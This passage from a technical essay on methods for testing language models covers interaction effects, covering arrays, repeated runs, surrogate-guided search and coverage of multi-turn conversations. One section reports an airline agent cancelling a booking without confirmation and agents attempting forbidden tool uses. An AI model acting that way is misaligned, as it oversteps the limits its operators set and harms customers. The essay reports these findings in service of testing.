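interaction = actual score − (baseline + effect of format + effect of persona + effect of urgency)

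Suppose the shop's model correctly answers 90% of short, polite messages from customers with a receipt. Rudeness alone lowers this by 5 percentage points, length alone by 5 and a missing receipt alone by 10, so the formula predicts 70% for all three together. If the actual figure is 50%, the interaction is −20 points. But rudeness and length together could account for that whole extra loss, whether or not the customer has a receipt. To identify a 3-way effect, the tester must also subtract the interaction of each pair.

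### Pairs of conflicting principles

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues used pairs of values to test model specifications, developers' documents on how their models should behave, in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025). They started with 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation", that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They sampled 150,000 pairs, or 2.7% of the 3,307 × 3,306 / 2 = 5,466,471 possible pairs.

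For each pair of values, a language model wrote a request that forces a choice between them, plus two versions in which the user already favours one side. One request is for a paragraph, with no caveats, promising a company's board that moving to the cloud will halve computing costs. Removing refusals and incomplete attempts left more than 410,000 scenarios.

They ran these scenarios on twelve models from four companies and scored each response from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. In a varied subset of 300,000 scenarios, at least two models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000, and most models diverged substantially in more than 70,000.

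Disagreement among models also pointed to problems in the specification. Three judge models checked the responses of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. The judges faulted all five responses in 1.1% of randomly sampled scenarios and in 5.1% of scenarios where the OpenAI models strongly disagreed with each other. Zhang and colleagues traced some of these cases to contradictions in the specification, such as telling models both to assume that users mean well and to withhold risky information. The rates are approximate, because any two judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of the responses.

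Testing pairs of values was a productive way to find problems, but every scenario used only two values, so the study does not show whether larger combinations would find more. There are about six billion possible sets of three values.

Covering arrays would not help much here. They reduce the number of tests by covering many pairs in each one, but each of these scenarios contains only one chosen pair, so covering every pair would take at least 5.5 million scenarios. Scenarios with ten values each would contain 45 pairs and could reduce the minimum to about 121,000, but a single response would then have to resolve many conflicts at once, and a judge could hardly tell how the model had resolved any one of them.

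### Failures that occur only some of the time

Running each prompt only once can miss many failures. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) ran 5,694 safety prompts on Qwen 2.5 7B five times each, then separately 150 times each. The share of unsafe responses hardly changed (7.50% and 7.54%), but the number of prompts that drew at least one unsafe response rose from 771 to 1,554. For Gemma 3n E4B, that number rose from 84 to 290.

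Some of the additional failures may be the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags one in 200 safe responses has a 53% chance of flagging at least one of 150 safe responses. In a check of 200 responses, the judge and a human agreed on 80%.

If a combination makes the model fail with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. When p is 0.1, a 95% chance of seeing the failure requires 0.9^n to be at most 0.05, so n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(0.9) = 28.4, or 29 runs. When p is 0.01, it takes 299 runs.

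The tester can give every combination in a covering array that many runs by repeating the whole array. The table shows the total number of runs this takes for 20 factors with four values each.

| Combinations covered | One run of each test | 29 runs (p = 0.1) | 299 runs (p = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-way | 37 | 1,073 | 11,063 |
| 3-way | 209 | 6,061 | 62,491 |
| 4-way | 1,126 | 32,654 | 336,674 |

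With 15,000 queries, a tester can run the 4-way array 13 times. That is too few to reliably detect failures that occur 10% of the time, so the tester would have to test 3-way combinations instead, or pairs if failures occur 1% of the time.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest studying arrays in which every combination appears several times. The repetitions can then come from different tests, so the same queries also cover more of the larger combinations.

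Randomness in the model's outputs also removes most of an array's advantage over random tests for finding any one failure. Suppose a failure needs one particular 4-way combination of four-valued factors. A perfect array would need 4^4 = 256 tests to cover every such combination. If the failure always occurs when the combination is present, random testing needs 766 tests for a 95% chance of finding it, three times as many as the array. If the failure occurs only 10% of the time, the array must be run 29 times for the same 95% chance, which takes 7,424 tests. Random testing needs about 7,670, only 3% more.

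A tester can avoid much of this extra work by having the model always choose its most likely next word. Wan and Wang did this, and about 90% of the two Qwen models' failures recurred when they reran the same inputs. Fewer than 1% of the passing tests they repeated turned into failures. However, if the shop's customers use the model with randomness switched on, they may get wrong answers that this kind of test never produces.

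### An experiment that would count the factors

None of these studies counts how many factors each failure needs, as Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo did for software. An experiment with a complete grid could do so:

1. Choose ten factors with two values each, which gives 1,024 combinations, and write each combination into 20 different requests. With 30 runs of each message, this takes 614,400 responses, less than a quarter of the 2.6 million that Wan and Wang collected.
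2. For each combination that fails, find the smallest set of its values that raises the failure rate wherever they occur together. If rude messages from customers without a receipt fail 10% of the time in all 256 combinations that contain both values, the failure needs two factors. If they fail only when they are also long and written in French, it needs four.
3. Reword the failing messages without changing any of the ten values, and run them again to see whether the failures recur.
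4. Have people check a sample of the failures, so that the judge's mistakes do not count as complex interactions.
5. Use the stored results to work out which failures 2-way, 3-way and 4-way arrays would have found, and compare them with random sets of the same size.

If nearly all failures depended on at most four factors and still occurred after rewording, covering arrays would be a sound way to test for failures of this kind. But if results differed as much between two wordings of the same combination as between two different combinations, the list of factors would be missing something important, and covering larger combinations of the same factors would not fix that.

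## Can a statistical model predict tests that were never run?

A tester who uses a covering array chooses every test in advance, so early results can't influence which tests are run later. But if rude messages about refunds keep failing and polite questions about delivery keep passing, the shop's tester can guess how some untested messages will turn out. A surrogate is a statistical model that makes such guesses systematically and takes little compute. The tester fits it to the results so far, uses it to predict the remaining tests, and next runs those whose results would be most informative. The discount model in Discount Model Search also guides a search, but it does not predict scores.

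### Predicting a score from nearby tests

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar messages get similar scores. It gives every untested message a predicted score and a standard deviation, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. Before any tests, all messages have the same prediction, called the prior. Each result then moves the predictions for similar messages towards the observed score and makes them more certain.

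A common formula for similarity is:

similarity = exp(−distance² / 2)

The unit of distance here is the length scale, which sets how far the influence of a test reaches. With a single tested message, and a model that always gives the same reply, the predictions are:

predicted score = prior score + similarity × (observed score − prior score)

standard deviation = prior deviation × √(1 − similarity²)

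With many tests, the program takes a weighted combination of all the results. Tests that lie close together share their weight, because their results largely repeat each other.

Suppose the shop's tester starts with a prior score of 0.3 and a prior deviation of 0.2, and the first message draws a reply that scores 0.5 for wrongness. The tester can afford one more query and has two candidates. Message A is half a length scale from the tested message, and message B is two length scales away. The upper-confidence rule picks the candidate with the higher value of:

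priority = predicted score + κ × standard deviation

The number κ sets how much the tester values uncertainty.

| | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the tested message | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| Predicted score | 0.476 | 0.327 |
| Standard deviation | 0.094 | 0.198 |
| Priority with κ = 1 | 0.570 | 0.525 |
| Priority with κ = 2 | 0.664 | 0.723 |

With κ = 1, the tester runs A, which is more likely to fail. Raising κ to 2 makes the tester run B instead, because so little is known about B that it could fail badly.

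### Surrogate-Assisted Illumination

Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2018) combined this rule with MAP-Elites in *Data-Efficient Design Exploration through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination*. Their algorithm, known as SAIL, looks for the best design in every cell while running as few real tests as possible. They tried it on cross-sections of aircraft wings, where each test is a simulation of the airflow. Ten numbers define a wing, and the two descriptors are the height of its highest point and the position of that point. A grid of 25 × 25 gives 625 cells, of which 577 can hold a wing. The algorithm works as follows:

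1. Start. The program simulates 50 wings spread evenly over the possible designs and fits a Gaussian process to the results.
2. Acquisition map. It runs MAP-Elites without any simulations, using the upper-confidence priority as the quality score. The result is a map with the most promising candidate for each cell.
3. New samples. It picks ten cells spread evenly over this map, simulates the candidates in them and refits the Gaussian process. It then returns to step 2, until it has used 1,000 simulations.
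4. Prediction map. It runs MAP-Elites on the surrogate once more, this time with the predicted score alone. Each cell now holds the wing that the surrogate rates as best.

When Gaier and colleagues simulated the wings in the final map, 90% of the drag predictions were within 5% of the true value. A standard optimiser needed about 1,000 simulations to find a similarly good wing for one cell. They also found that choosing samples by the upper-confidence rule made predictions for the best wings about ten times as accurate as spreading the samples evenly. Choosing by predicted score alone or by uncertainty alone helped less.

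How many simulations the surrogate saves is less certain. Gaier and colleagues report that MAP-Elites could not match SAIL even with 100,000 simulations. But *BOP-Elites, a Bayesian Optimisation Approach to Quality Diversity Search* (Kent, Gaier and colleagues, 2023) compared the two on a version of the same wing problem, using a 625-cell grid. SAIL's prediction map got a QD score of 1,875 with 1,250 simulations. MAP-Elites scored 293 with the same number and 2,059 with 50,000. The surrogate therefore still greatly reduced the number of simulations needed, but not by a factor of a hundred.

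### When the cell depends on the reply

In step 2, the program must place thousands of candidates in cells without running them. Gaier and colleagues could do this because a wing's shape can be measured before any simulation. Prompt descriptors can also be measured before a test is run. The shop's tester could represent each candidate as a list of factor values and have a language model write only the few messages chosen for testing.

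Response descriptors break the assumption, because they require a reply. An algorithm called SPHEN deals with this by fitting a second surrogate to the descriptors, but it treats the predicted cell as certain. BOP-Elites, the algorithm by Kent and colleagues, fits a Gaussian process to each descriptor as well as to the score, and works out the probability that a candidate will land in each cell:

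value of a test = sum over all cells of (probability of landing in the cell × expected improvement there)

The expected improvement is the average amount by which the new score would exceed the best score already in the cell, counting any shortfall as zero. An empty cell has a best score of zero. Suppose a message to the shop has a 70% chance of drawing a long apology and a 30% chance of drawing a short, rude reply. The expected improvement is 0.1 in the cell for long apologies and 0.5 in the cell for short, rude replies, which is still empty. The message's value is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.22, and most of that comes from the less likely cell.

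On a simulated robot arm with 625 cells, BOP-Elites reached a QD score of 500 with 1,250 trials. With the same number of trials, SPHEN reached 464 and MAP-Elites reached 140. MAP-Elites needed 50,000 trials to reach 493.

However, the program can keep trying to fill cells that the arm cannot reach. Just inside the edge of the arm's reach, the surrogate may give a candidate almost a 50% chance of landing in the neighboring unreachable cell. That cell is always empty, so the expected improvement stays large. Kent and colleagues had to add a rule that ignores cells with too low a probability. A map of a language model's replies would probably need a similar rule.

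These experiments used at most two descriptors and ten input numbers, and the same design always got the same score. Language models are much less consistent, and researchers have tried surrogates on them for more modest goals than filling a map.

### Which prompts to run again

Broadwater and Broadwater ran the same safety prompts five times and then 150 times. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 4,923 prompts drew no unsafe response in the first five runs, but 790 of these (16%) drew at least one in the 150 runs. The researchers used a surrogate model to look for these missed failures, so that they could tell which prompts were worth the extra runs.

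They described each prompt by an embedding of 1,024 numbers and 35 simple features of the text, such as readability and punctuation. They trained a set of decision trees to predict unsafe responses from the first five runs alone. They gave the trees none of the results of the 150 runs, and made each prompt's prediction with trees trained on prompts with other intents.

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
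|---|---|---|
| Prompts with no failure in five runs | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Hidden failures among them | 790 | 214 |
| Prompts in the top-ranked 10% | 493 | 561 |
| Hidden failures in the top 10% | 201 (25.4%) | 40 (18.7%) |

A random tenth of the prompts would contain about 10% of the hidden failures. For Qwen, the same number of extra runs on randomly chosen prompts would have exposed about 79 failing prompts instead of 201.

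A simple method achieves most of this gain. Ranking prompts by their average similarity to the five nearest prompts that had already failed was 2.4 times as good as random choice for Qwen, compared with 2.5 times for the decision trees. For Gemma the figures were 1.7 and 1.9. Failures seem to cluster among similar prompts, as a surrogate requires. But about three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures and four fifths of Gemma's were outside the top-ranked tenth of prompts, and Broadwater and Broadwater warn that a low predicted risk does not prove that a prompt is safe.

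### Estimating an average from fewer answers

Active testing instead uses a surrogate to estimate a model's average score when checking each answer is expensive. The tester has a large pool of questions but gets correct answers, called labels, for only a few of them. The surrogate is usually another language model, often a smaller one, and the tester labels more of the questions that are difficult for the surrogate. Testing more hard questions would make the estimated score too low, so the tester gives them less weight. If a question was twice as likely to be chosen as under random selection, its result counts half as much.

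In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) tried this on classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. The estimate's error was typically 25% to 50% lower than with randomly chosen questions. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well for testing a model with 70 billion.

The method does not carry over directly to longer answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted it to generated text in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* and found that it did no better than choosing questions at random. One reason is that the surrogate can word the same answer in many ways, which makes it look uncertain when it is not. Another is that the correction can make the estimate worse. If a question is easy for the surrogate but hard for the tested model, the tester seldom picks it,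 and the correction gives it a very large weight when it is picked.

Liu and colleagues instead had a smaller model answer each question ten times, and sorted the questions into five groups by how much the meaning of the answers varied. They then used an approximate form of a classical rule:

labels for a group ∝ number of questions in it × standard deviation of the results in it

For example, a model might correctly answer 99% of one group of 500 questions and 50% of a second group of the same size. The standard deviations are about 0.1 and 0.5, so of 60 labels, 10 should go to the first group and 50 to the second. Questions within a group have equal weights, which avoids extreme weights.

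Across four benchmarks, this method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random choice to reach the same accuracy, with an average reduction of 22.9%. On one benchmark, 144 labels gave the same accuracy as 200 randomly chosen ones. All the questions had answers that a program could check, and Liu and colleagues consider open-ended answers an unsolved problem.

A poor surrogate does limited harm in active testing. The final estimate uses only real results, so a bad choice of questions makes it less precise but does not bias it. However, the savings are small compared with the growth in the number of cells, and testing can produce an accurate average while leaving a failure undiscovered. *ProEval* (2026) uses one Gaussian process both to estimate the average score and to find inputs whose score passes a failure threshold.

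### Predicting large combinations from small ones

*TestifAI* comes closest to predicting untested cells of a grid. It tests a classifier on inputs with every combination of one or two kinds of damage, then predicts the results for three or four kinds. Three kinds of damage at five strengths each give 216 tests, including the one on undamaged inputs. The tester runs the 91 tests with at most two kinds and predicts the results of the other 125.

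If the kinds of damage acted independently, we could predict their combined effect by multiplying the results for each kind. A classifier that stays correct on 90%, 80% and 70% of inputs under three kinds of damage would stay correct on about 50% under all three (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7). Because the kinds often interact, *TestifAI* instead predicts the combined effect with a set of decision trees trained on the results for single kinds and pairs.

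Four of the five tasks involved images. In the fifth, RoBERTa, a small language model, decided whether two questions meant the same thing after the program had inserted synonyms, typing errors and contractions. The overall prediction error was below 7%, with at least 58% fewer runs of the classifier. Predictions were worst where all three kinds of change were strong, with an error of up to 10.9 percentage points. Training on the small combinations first gave better predictions than training on the same number of tests picked at random from the whole grid.

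With four kinds of damage, a smaller share of the tests has to be run, since only 171 of the 1,296 involve two kinds or fewer, and the average error stayed similar. But each test result is an accuracy over at least 1,000 inputs. A combination that ruins one input in a thousand would hardly change that accuracy, so predicting it well does not reveal rare failures. None of the tasks involved a model that writes free text.

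### Predictions in many dimensions

A Gaussian process gives little information about messages far from any test, and with many descriptors, nearly all messages are far from any test. Suppose the tester has run 15,000 random tests and the length scale is 0.1 on descriptors that range from 0 to 1. With two descriptors, a new message typically has a similarity of 0.999 to the nearest test. With ten, the nearest test is at least 3.3 length scales away on average, and the similarity falls to about 0.004. The Gaussian process then returns almost exactly its prior, which reflects the tester's initial assumptions.

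The upper-confidence rule can also send too many tests near the edges of a space with many dimensions, because uncertainty tends to be highest there (*BOCK*, 2018). The share of the space within 0.05 of an edge rises from 19% with two descriptors to 65% with ten. The shop's tester could run mostly messages that are extreme in some way, such as the rudest or the longest possible.

In *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024) dispute the common view, mentioned by Kent and colleagues, that Gaussian processes are unsuitable beyond about ten dimensions. They increased the surrogate's expected length scales as dimensions were added, and this simple change beat the best specialised methods on several real problems. *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) takes the idea to its extreme with a linear surrogate,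 in which each dimension adds a separate effect.

Both studies, however, searched for a single best solution. That kind of search can succeed even if the surrogate is wrong about most of the space, as long as it gets the general direction right, but mapping failures requires reasonable predictions everywhere. Using longer length scales also means assuming that the score changes more slowly. If a language model's behaviour changes abruptly, as Munshi and colleagues found at certain levels of authority, the surrogate will make wrong predictions with high confidence.

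Another way to handle many dimensions is to assume that the score is a sum of terms that each depend on only some of the inputs. *Additive Gaussian Processes* (Duvenaud, Nickisch and Rasmussen, 2011) develops a surrogate of this kind. For ten descriptors with five levels each, a model with single-descriptor and pairwise effects has 1 + 10 × 4 + 45 × 16 = 761 parameters to estimate, while the full grid has 9,765,625 cells. A budget of 15,000 queries gives about 20 results per parameter.

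The saving depends on whether any failures require three or more properties at once, which is part of what the tester wants to find out. Suppose the shop's model fails only on rude, long messages from customers without a receipt. Every test with at most two of these properties passes, so a statistical model built from single effects and pairs predicts that a test with all three will also pass. The estimated uncertainty will be low too, because there is plenty of data on every pair.

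Duvenaud and colleagues can include larger interactions in their surrogate, but they can estimate the strength of those interactions only from tests that contain them. *TestifAI* has the same weakness, and its predictions improved when the training data included some tests with three kinds of damage. A tester who relies on the effects of small combinations should therefore reserve some tests for random large combinations to check whether the predictions hold there.

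### Noisy judges and new versions

The wing and robot surrogates learned from exact scores, but a language model's replies vary, and so do the judge's verdicts. If repeated scores for one message have a standard deviation of 0.2, equal to the prior deviation in the shop's example, one test reduces the uncertainty about that message only from 0.20 to 0.14, and reduces the uncertainty about neighbouring messages even less. Repeated runs help, and *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) reports that choosing adaptively which prompts to rerun reduces uncertainty faster when the budget is small.

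Repeating tests does not remove a judge's consistent mistakes. If the judge always marks a certain kind of harmless refusal as unsafe, the surrogate learns to predict that mistake, and further tests scored by the same judge appear to confirm the prediction. In the hidden-failure study, one automatic judge scored both the five runs and the 150, so some of the success in ranking prompts may come from predicting the judge's mistakes.

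Wrong labels can cause a similar problem in active testing. Berrada and colleagues found that a 70-billion-parameter surrogate gave poor estimates on film reviews. They inspected the 45 reviews on which the tested model had done worst and found that 75% had the wrong label. After they removed the suspicious reviews, the method worked again.

The surrogate may also mispredict how a new version of the model will perform, because it was trained on results from the old one. An update that fixes errors about refunds may introduce errors about delivery, which the old results would not show. Broadwater and Broadwater did not test whether their rankings carry over to a changed system, and they call for evaluating the system again when it changes.

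Old results can still help a tester decide what to test first. Berrada and colleagues found that the older Llama 2 models were good surrogates for choosing questions to put to the newer Gemma 3, but they based the estimate itself on Gemma 3's answers.

### Predicted cells are not covered cells

A surrogate can fill a whole map with predictions, and the result looks just like a map of tests. Kent and colleagues used the surrogates from 1,250 trials of the robot arm on the 625-cell grid to predict designs for a finer grid of 2,500 cells. The trials could have reached at most half of those cells. Yet when the team ran the predicted designs, the QD score was 1,765, slightly higher than the 1,742 that MAP-Elites achieved with 50,000 trials.

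The predictions were good, but the researchers knew this only because they ran the designs. They scored a design as zero if it landed in a different cell from the predicted one. Testers of language models should likewise report the share of cells with a real result separately from the share with only a prediction. They can check the predictions by running tests in a random sample of the predicted cells. The sample must be random because accuracy in the cells that the search selected is weak evidence of accuracy in the cells it skipped.

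No test has reached the cell for rude, long messages in the shop's nine-cell archive. Its neighbours scored 0.6 and 0.7, so a surrogate would probably predict a high score there, which is a good reason to test it next. Coverage stays at 7/9 until the tester does so.

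## How fast does the space of conversations grow?

With fixed maps, covering arrays and surrogates, each test is a single message. In a conversation, the customer chooses a new message at every turn. Suppose the shop's tester sorts customers' messages into ten types, such as a question, a complaint, a refund request and a threat to leave. Over eight turns, there are 10^8, or 100 million, sequences of types. Each turn takes one query, so a budget of 15,000 queries is enough for 1,875 conversations, or about 0.002% of the sequences.

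Tracking more about each message makes the number of possible message sequences grow faster with conversation length. Five descriptors with five levels each give 3,125 types of message, so there are about 9 × 10^27 possible sequences of eight turns. Each further turn multiplies that number by 3,125.

### Replies branch the tree

These counts leave out the model's replies. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* (2025) writes a reply as a function of the whole conversation so far:

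reply k = model(message 1, reply 1, message 2, reply 2, …, message k)

The second reply from the shop's model depends on its first reply as well as on the customer's messages, so the same messages can lead to different conversations. If the tester classes each reply only as correct, wrong or refusing, each turn has 10 × 3 = 30 outcomes, and eight turns have 30^8, or about 656 billion. The tester can't choose the model's replies, so if the model misstates the returns period in 5% of its first replies, it takes 20 attempts on average to see how a conversation continues from that mistake.

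A fixed script also stops making sense once the model gives an unexpected reply. Suppose the tester expects the model to ask for a receipt, so the script's second message is "No, I lost it". If the model instead asks whether the customer wants a refund or an exchange, that message doesn't answer the question. If each reply has an 80% chance of being the expected kind, all seven replies before the eighth message will be as expected in only 0.8^7, or about 21%, of runs.

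Scripted tests can be wrong even for older chatbots that follow written rules. *Test Case Generation for Dialogflow Task-Based Chatbots* (Rapisarda, Clerissi and colleagues, 2025) compared three tools that write test conversations for seven such chatbots. Botium, the standard tool, predicts replies from the chatbot's design files, and only 61% of its tests were correct. The paper's own tool runs the chatbot and records its replies, and 95% of its tests were correct. Recorded replies are less useful for testing a language model, which may reply differently in the next run.

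The alternative is a tester that reacts to the model's replies. *TurnFlow* (2026) uses simulated users because real users respond to what the model has just told them. *Configurable multi-agent framework for scalable and realistic testing of llm-based agents* (2025) describes a system that picks each message based on the intended topic and tone, the feedback from earlier turns, and whether to follow up, switch or repeat.

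A reactive tester can still fail to reach the situation it is meant to test. In *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a language model adapted each message to the previous reply while working towards a set goal. Depending on the agent, 5% to 19% of the tests of ordinary tasks were inconclusive, for example because the conversation never reached the situation being tested. Coverage figures should therefore count the conversations that took place rather than those that were planned.

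### Three weaker goals

Since nobody can run every sequence, testers settle for covering parts of conversations. The table shows three such goals for ten message types.

| Goal | Items to cover | Conversations that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Every message type at least once | 10 | 2 of eight turns |
| Every transition from one type to the next | 100 | 15 of eight turns |
| Every ordering of three different types | 720 | 14 of ten turns |
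| Every sequence of eight messages | 100,000,000 | 100,000,000 of eight turns |

Covering every type once does not test whether order matters. The shop's model might handle a complaint well at the start of a conversation but badly after a refusal, and one test of a complaint would not show the difference. Even covering every type once can be hard when a language model writes the tests, because it may concentrate on the most prominent topic. *Coverage-Aware Test Generation for Conversational AI Agents* describes a tool that tracks which user intents it has covered and directs each new round of tests towards the rest. On a general support assistant, its tests covered 86.6% of 127 reference queries, compared with 15.7% for a common tool that writes all its tests in one pass.

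Transition coverage requires every type to directly follow every type, including itself, for a total of 10 × 10 = 100 pairs. An eight-turn conversation contains seven transitions, so the tester needs at least 15 conversations. Fifteen are enough because a single long sequence can use each transition exactly once, and the tester can cut it into conversations of at most eight turns. Transition coverage doesn't account for the turns before each pair. A pair at the end of an eight-turn conversation can follow a million different openings, and the tester may have tried only one of them.

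The third goal requires any three message types to appear in all six orders, with other messages allowed in between. It covers effects that span several turns, such as a complaint that matters only because the customer made a threat much earlier. It does not specify how far apart the messages are and, in its usual form, does not cover repetition of the same type.

### States and transitions in scripted chatbots

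The second goal comes from chatbots that follow a written flow. Google Cloud's documentation for its chatbot platform Dialogflow CX describes a conversation as a state machine whose states are called pages. Exactly one page is current, and at each turn the conversation either stays there or moves to another page. Google Cloud defines transition coverage as the percentage of possible page transitions that appear in the test cases. State coverage is the percentage of pages that appear in them.

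Suppose the shop had a scripted chatbot with five pages: start, order number, reason, approval and refusal. It has five transitions:

1. From start to order number.
2. From order number back to itself, if the number is invalid.
3. From order number to reason.
4. From reason to approval.
5. From reason to refusal.

One test, in which the chatbot approves a return, visits four of the five pages and uses three of the five transitions. A second test, which ends in a refusal, raises state coverage to 100% but transition coverage to only 80%, because neither test includes an invalid order number.

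Such measures are recent even for scripted chatbots. *Coverage-based Strategies for the Automated Synthesis of Test Scenarios for Conversational Agents* (2024) proposed several because there was no established way to measure how much of a chatbot's design a set of tests covers. *Automated Testing of Task-based Chatbots* (2026) notes that existing tools mostly test single exchanges and rarely explore longer conversations.

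Covering transitions is a reasonable goal for these chatbots because the earlier conversation affects their behaviour only through the current page and a few stored details, such as the order number. If those details are the same, the chatbot does the same thing on the refusal page however the customer got there. One test of a transition is therefore good evidence about every conversation that uses it.

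A language model gives the tester no such summary. The shop's model may be about to approve a return in two conversations, but in one the customer admitted six messages earlier to wearing the shoes for a year. A map of states would put both conversations in the same state, even though the correct replies differ. The model may also become more compliant after a long argument, and no label on its latest reply would show that.

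If the model's behaviour depended only on the customer's last few messages, the tester could cover every run of that length instead. Runs of three messages would take 167 eight-turn conversations, runs of four would take 2,000, which is just over the budget of 1,875, and runs of five would take 25,000. But a language model can use anything in the conversation, so the tester couldn't safely stop at any length.

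### State maps for language models

Testers have still found state maps useful for language models that follow a workflow. Lin and colleagues tested four customer-service agents without seeing their instructions or code. Their program first holds 12 conversations of up to six turns with an agent (16 of up to ten turns for the banking agent). A language model then labels each reply with an activity, such as "request confirmation", and merges replies with the same label into one node of a graph. The program tests each node by replaying a known route to it and then trying something unusual there.

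With at most 50 such tests, the program covered between 39 and 46 distinct checks per agent on average, such as asking for confirmation before cancelling a booking. Without the graph, the tests covered 0.6 to 9.6 fewer. In one test, an airline agent cancelled an $8,872 booking without asking for confirmation. The customer withdrew the request in the next message, too late to stop the cancellation.

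The graphs are probably far from complete, however. One graph for the airline agent has 46 activities and 54 transitions. If it came from the usual 12 conversations of up to six turns, those conversations contained at most 60 steps from one reply to the next, and at least 90% of those steps were new transitions. With so few repeats, many more transitions probably remain undiscovered, and covering all 54 would provide little evidence about them. Each test also samples only one of the conversation histories that lead to its node.

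In a multi-agent system, the developer's code lists some of the transitions. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) extracts from the code the agents, the tools each may or may not use, and the other agents each can hand a conversation to. A small airline example has 13 such items to cover, and ten systems together have 403. These numbers stay small because they don't depend on conversation length.

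The tester cannot select one of these transitions directly, because the model decides whether to make it. In one example, Kahani and Bagherzadeh wanted an assistant to hand the user over to a Spanish-speaking colleague. The assistant answered the first three requests itself and handed the user over only on the fourth. With up to five attempts each, their program triggered about 70% of the permitted uses of tools. It also got agents to attempt a forbidden use in 23 of 248 cases. Kahani and Bagherzadeh stress that full coverage shows only that a test has exercised each part of the system, and that the answers may still be wrong or unsafe.

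### Sequence covering arrays

The third goal has its own kind of covering array. A sequence covering array is a list of orderings of the same events in which any t events appear in every possible order, not necessarily next to each other. Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues (2012) introduced it in *Combinatorial Methods for Event Sequence Testing*. Their array for four events needs only six orderings to put any three of them in every order. With four of the shop's message types as the events, it looks like this:

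| Test | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | question | threat | complaint | refund request |
| 2 | complaint | question | refund request | threat |
| 3 | complaint | threat | refund request | question |
| 4 | refund request | question | complaint | threat |
| 5 | refund request | threat | complaint | question |
| 6 | threat | question | refund request | complaint |

For example, a question, a complaint and a refund request appear in that order in test 1, with a threat in between. Gaps are allowed because, according to NIST's *Testing Event Sequences*, reported failures that involved a sequence generally depended on whether one event had happened at some point before another, not immediately before it.

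For pairs, any ordering and its reverse are enough to cover everything. For larger t, Kuhn and colleagues' program generates many random orderings, keeps the one that covers the most uncovered sequences, and adds its reverse. Because the program adds every ordering with its reverse, a sequence is uncovered only if its reverse is too, so the reversed ordering covers as many new sequences as the original. For ten events, the first ordering covers 120 of the 720 ordered triples and its reverse covers another 120.

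Random orderings alone also work well. With n events, there are n!/(n − t)! ordered choices of t events. A random ordering puts any given t events in a particular order with probability 1/t!. The calculation used for ordinary covering arrays then gives the number of random orderings that contain every sequence with at least 95% probability:

N = ln(n!/(n − t)! / 0.05) / −ln(1 − 1/t!)

For ten message types and t = 3, this is ln(720/0.05) / −ln(5/6) = 9.57/0.182, or 53 orderings. The table compares the results with Kuhn and colleagues' arrays.

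| t | Ordered choices | Random orderings (95% probability) | Built array |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90 | 11 | 2 |
| 3 | 720 | 53 | 14 |
| 4 | 5,040 | 271 | 72 |
| All 10 | 3,628,800 | not practical | 3,628,800 |

The arrays also grow slowly. NIST lists one with 44 orderings that covers all ordered triples of 100 events.

For the shop, 72 conversations of ten turns take only 720 queries. But as before, catching a failure that occurs only 10% of the time takes 29 runs. Repeating the array 29 times takes 2,088 conversations, and 15,000 queries allow only 1,500. Random orderings work better here. Across 1,500 of them, each ordered set of four appears about 62 times on average, and the chance that any of the 5,040 appears fewer than 29 times is under 3%.

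The idea also extends to messages with several descriptors. NIST mentions a version that covers ordered combinations of input values. Suppose each message has ten descriptors with five levels each. There are 1,125 pairs of values, so there are about 1.27 million ways for one pair to follow another at a later turn. If the tester picks every value at random, each of these sequences has a 3.8% chance of appearing in an eight-turn conversation. By the same calculation as above, about 440 conversations, or 3,500 queries, have a 95% chance of containing all of them. There are about 8 × 10^55 possible complete eight-turn conversations.

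### Orders that cannot occur and messages that repeat

Kuhn and colleagues developed the method for a military system in which people connect several devices to a laptop. Only about 7,000 of the 40,320 possible orders of its eight steps were valid and distinct. The team started from an array of 12 orderings of seven steps, but had to repair six by hand because they placed a scan before the step that opens the application. Some of the errors the team found depended on more than the order of two steps, so the two-test array could have missed them.

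Impossible orderings are harder to handle in conversations. A customer cannot dispute a refusal before the model has refused something, and the tester does not know in advance whether it will. An ordering that seems valid when the test is planned may therefore turn out to be impossible at, say, the third turn.

The standard array also can't test repetition, because it uses each event exactly once. The shop's model might abandon its 30-day rule only after the fourth complaint. Mercan and Yilmaz describe variants in which events may repeat or be left out. *Generalized Coverage Criteria for Combinatorial Sequence Testing* (2022) goes further and lets testers define groups of sequences with automata, simple machines that check whether a sequence matches a pattern. One group might be all conversations with at least four complaints after a refusal, but the tester still has to think of that pattern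 first.

Even a complete array guarantees little about a language model. *Sequence Covering Arrays* explains that the array finds all errors that result solely from the order of t or fewer tasks. It can miss errors that also depend on the wording of a message or on the model's replies in between.

### An early trial on answer options

Nobody appears to have published a test that uses a sequence covering array to order the turns of a conversation or the steps of an agent. The closest use on a language model is still the 2025 study in which Chandrasekaran and colleagues rearranged multiple-choice options for GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used the same six orderings as in the table above, with options in place of messages, instead of all 24. The results for their eight subjects varied widely:

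| Subject | Correct in original order | Answer changed in at least one of six orderings |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | 88% | 21% |
| US foreign policy | 86% | 29% |
| Geography | 83% | 30% |
| Prehistory | 73% | 45% |
| Philosophy | 72% | 50% |
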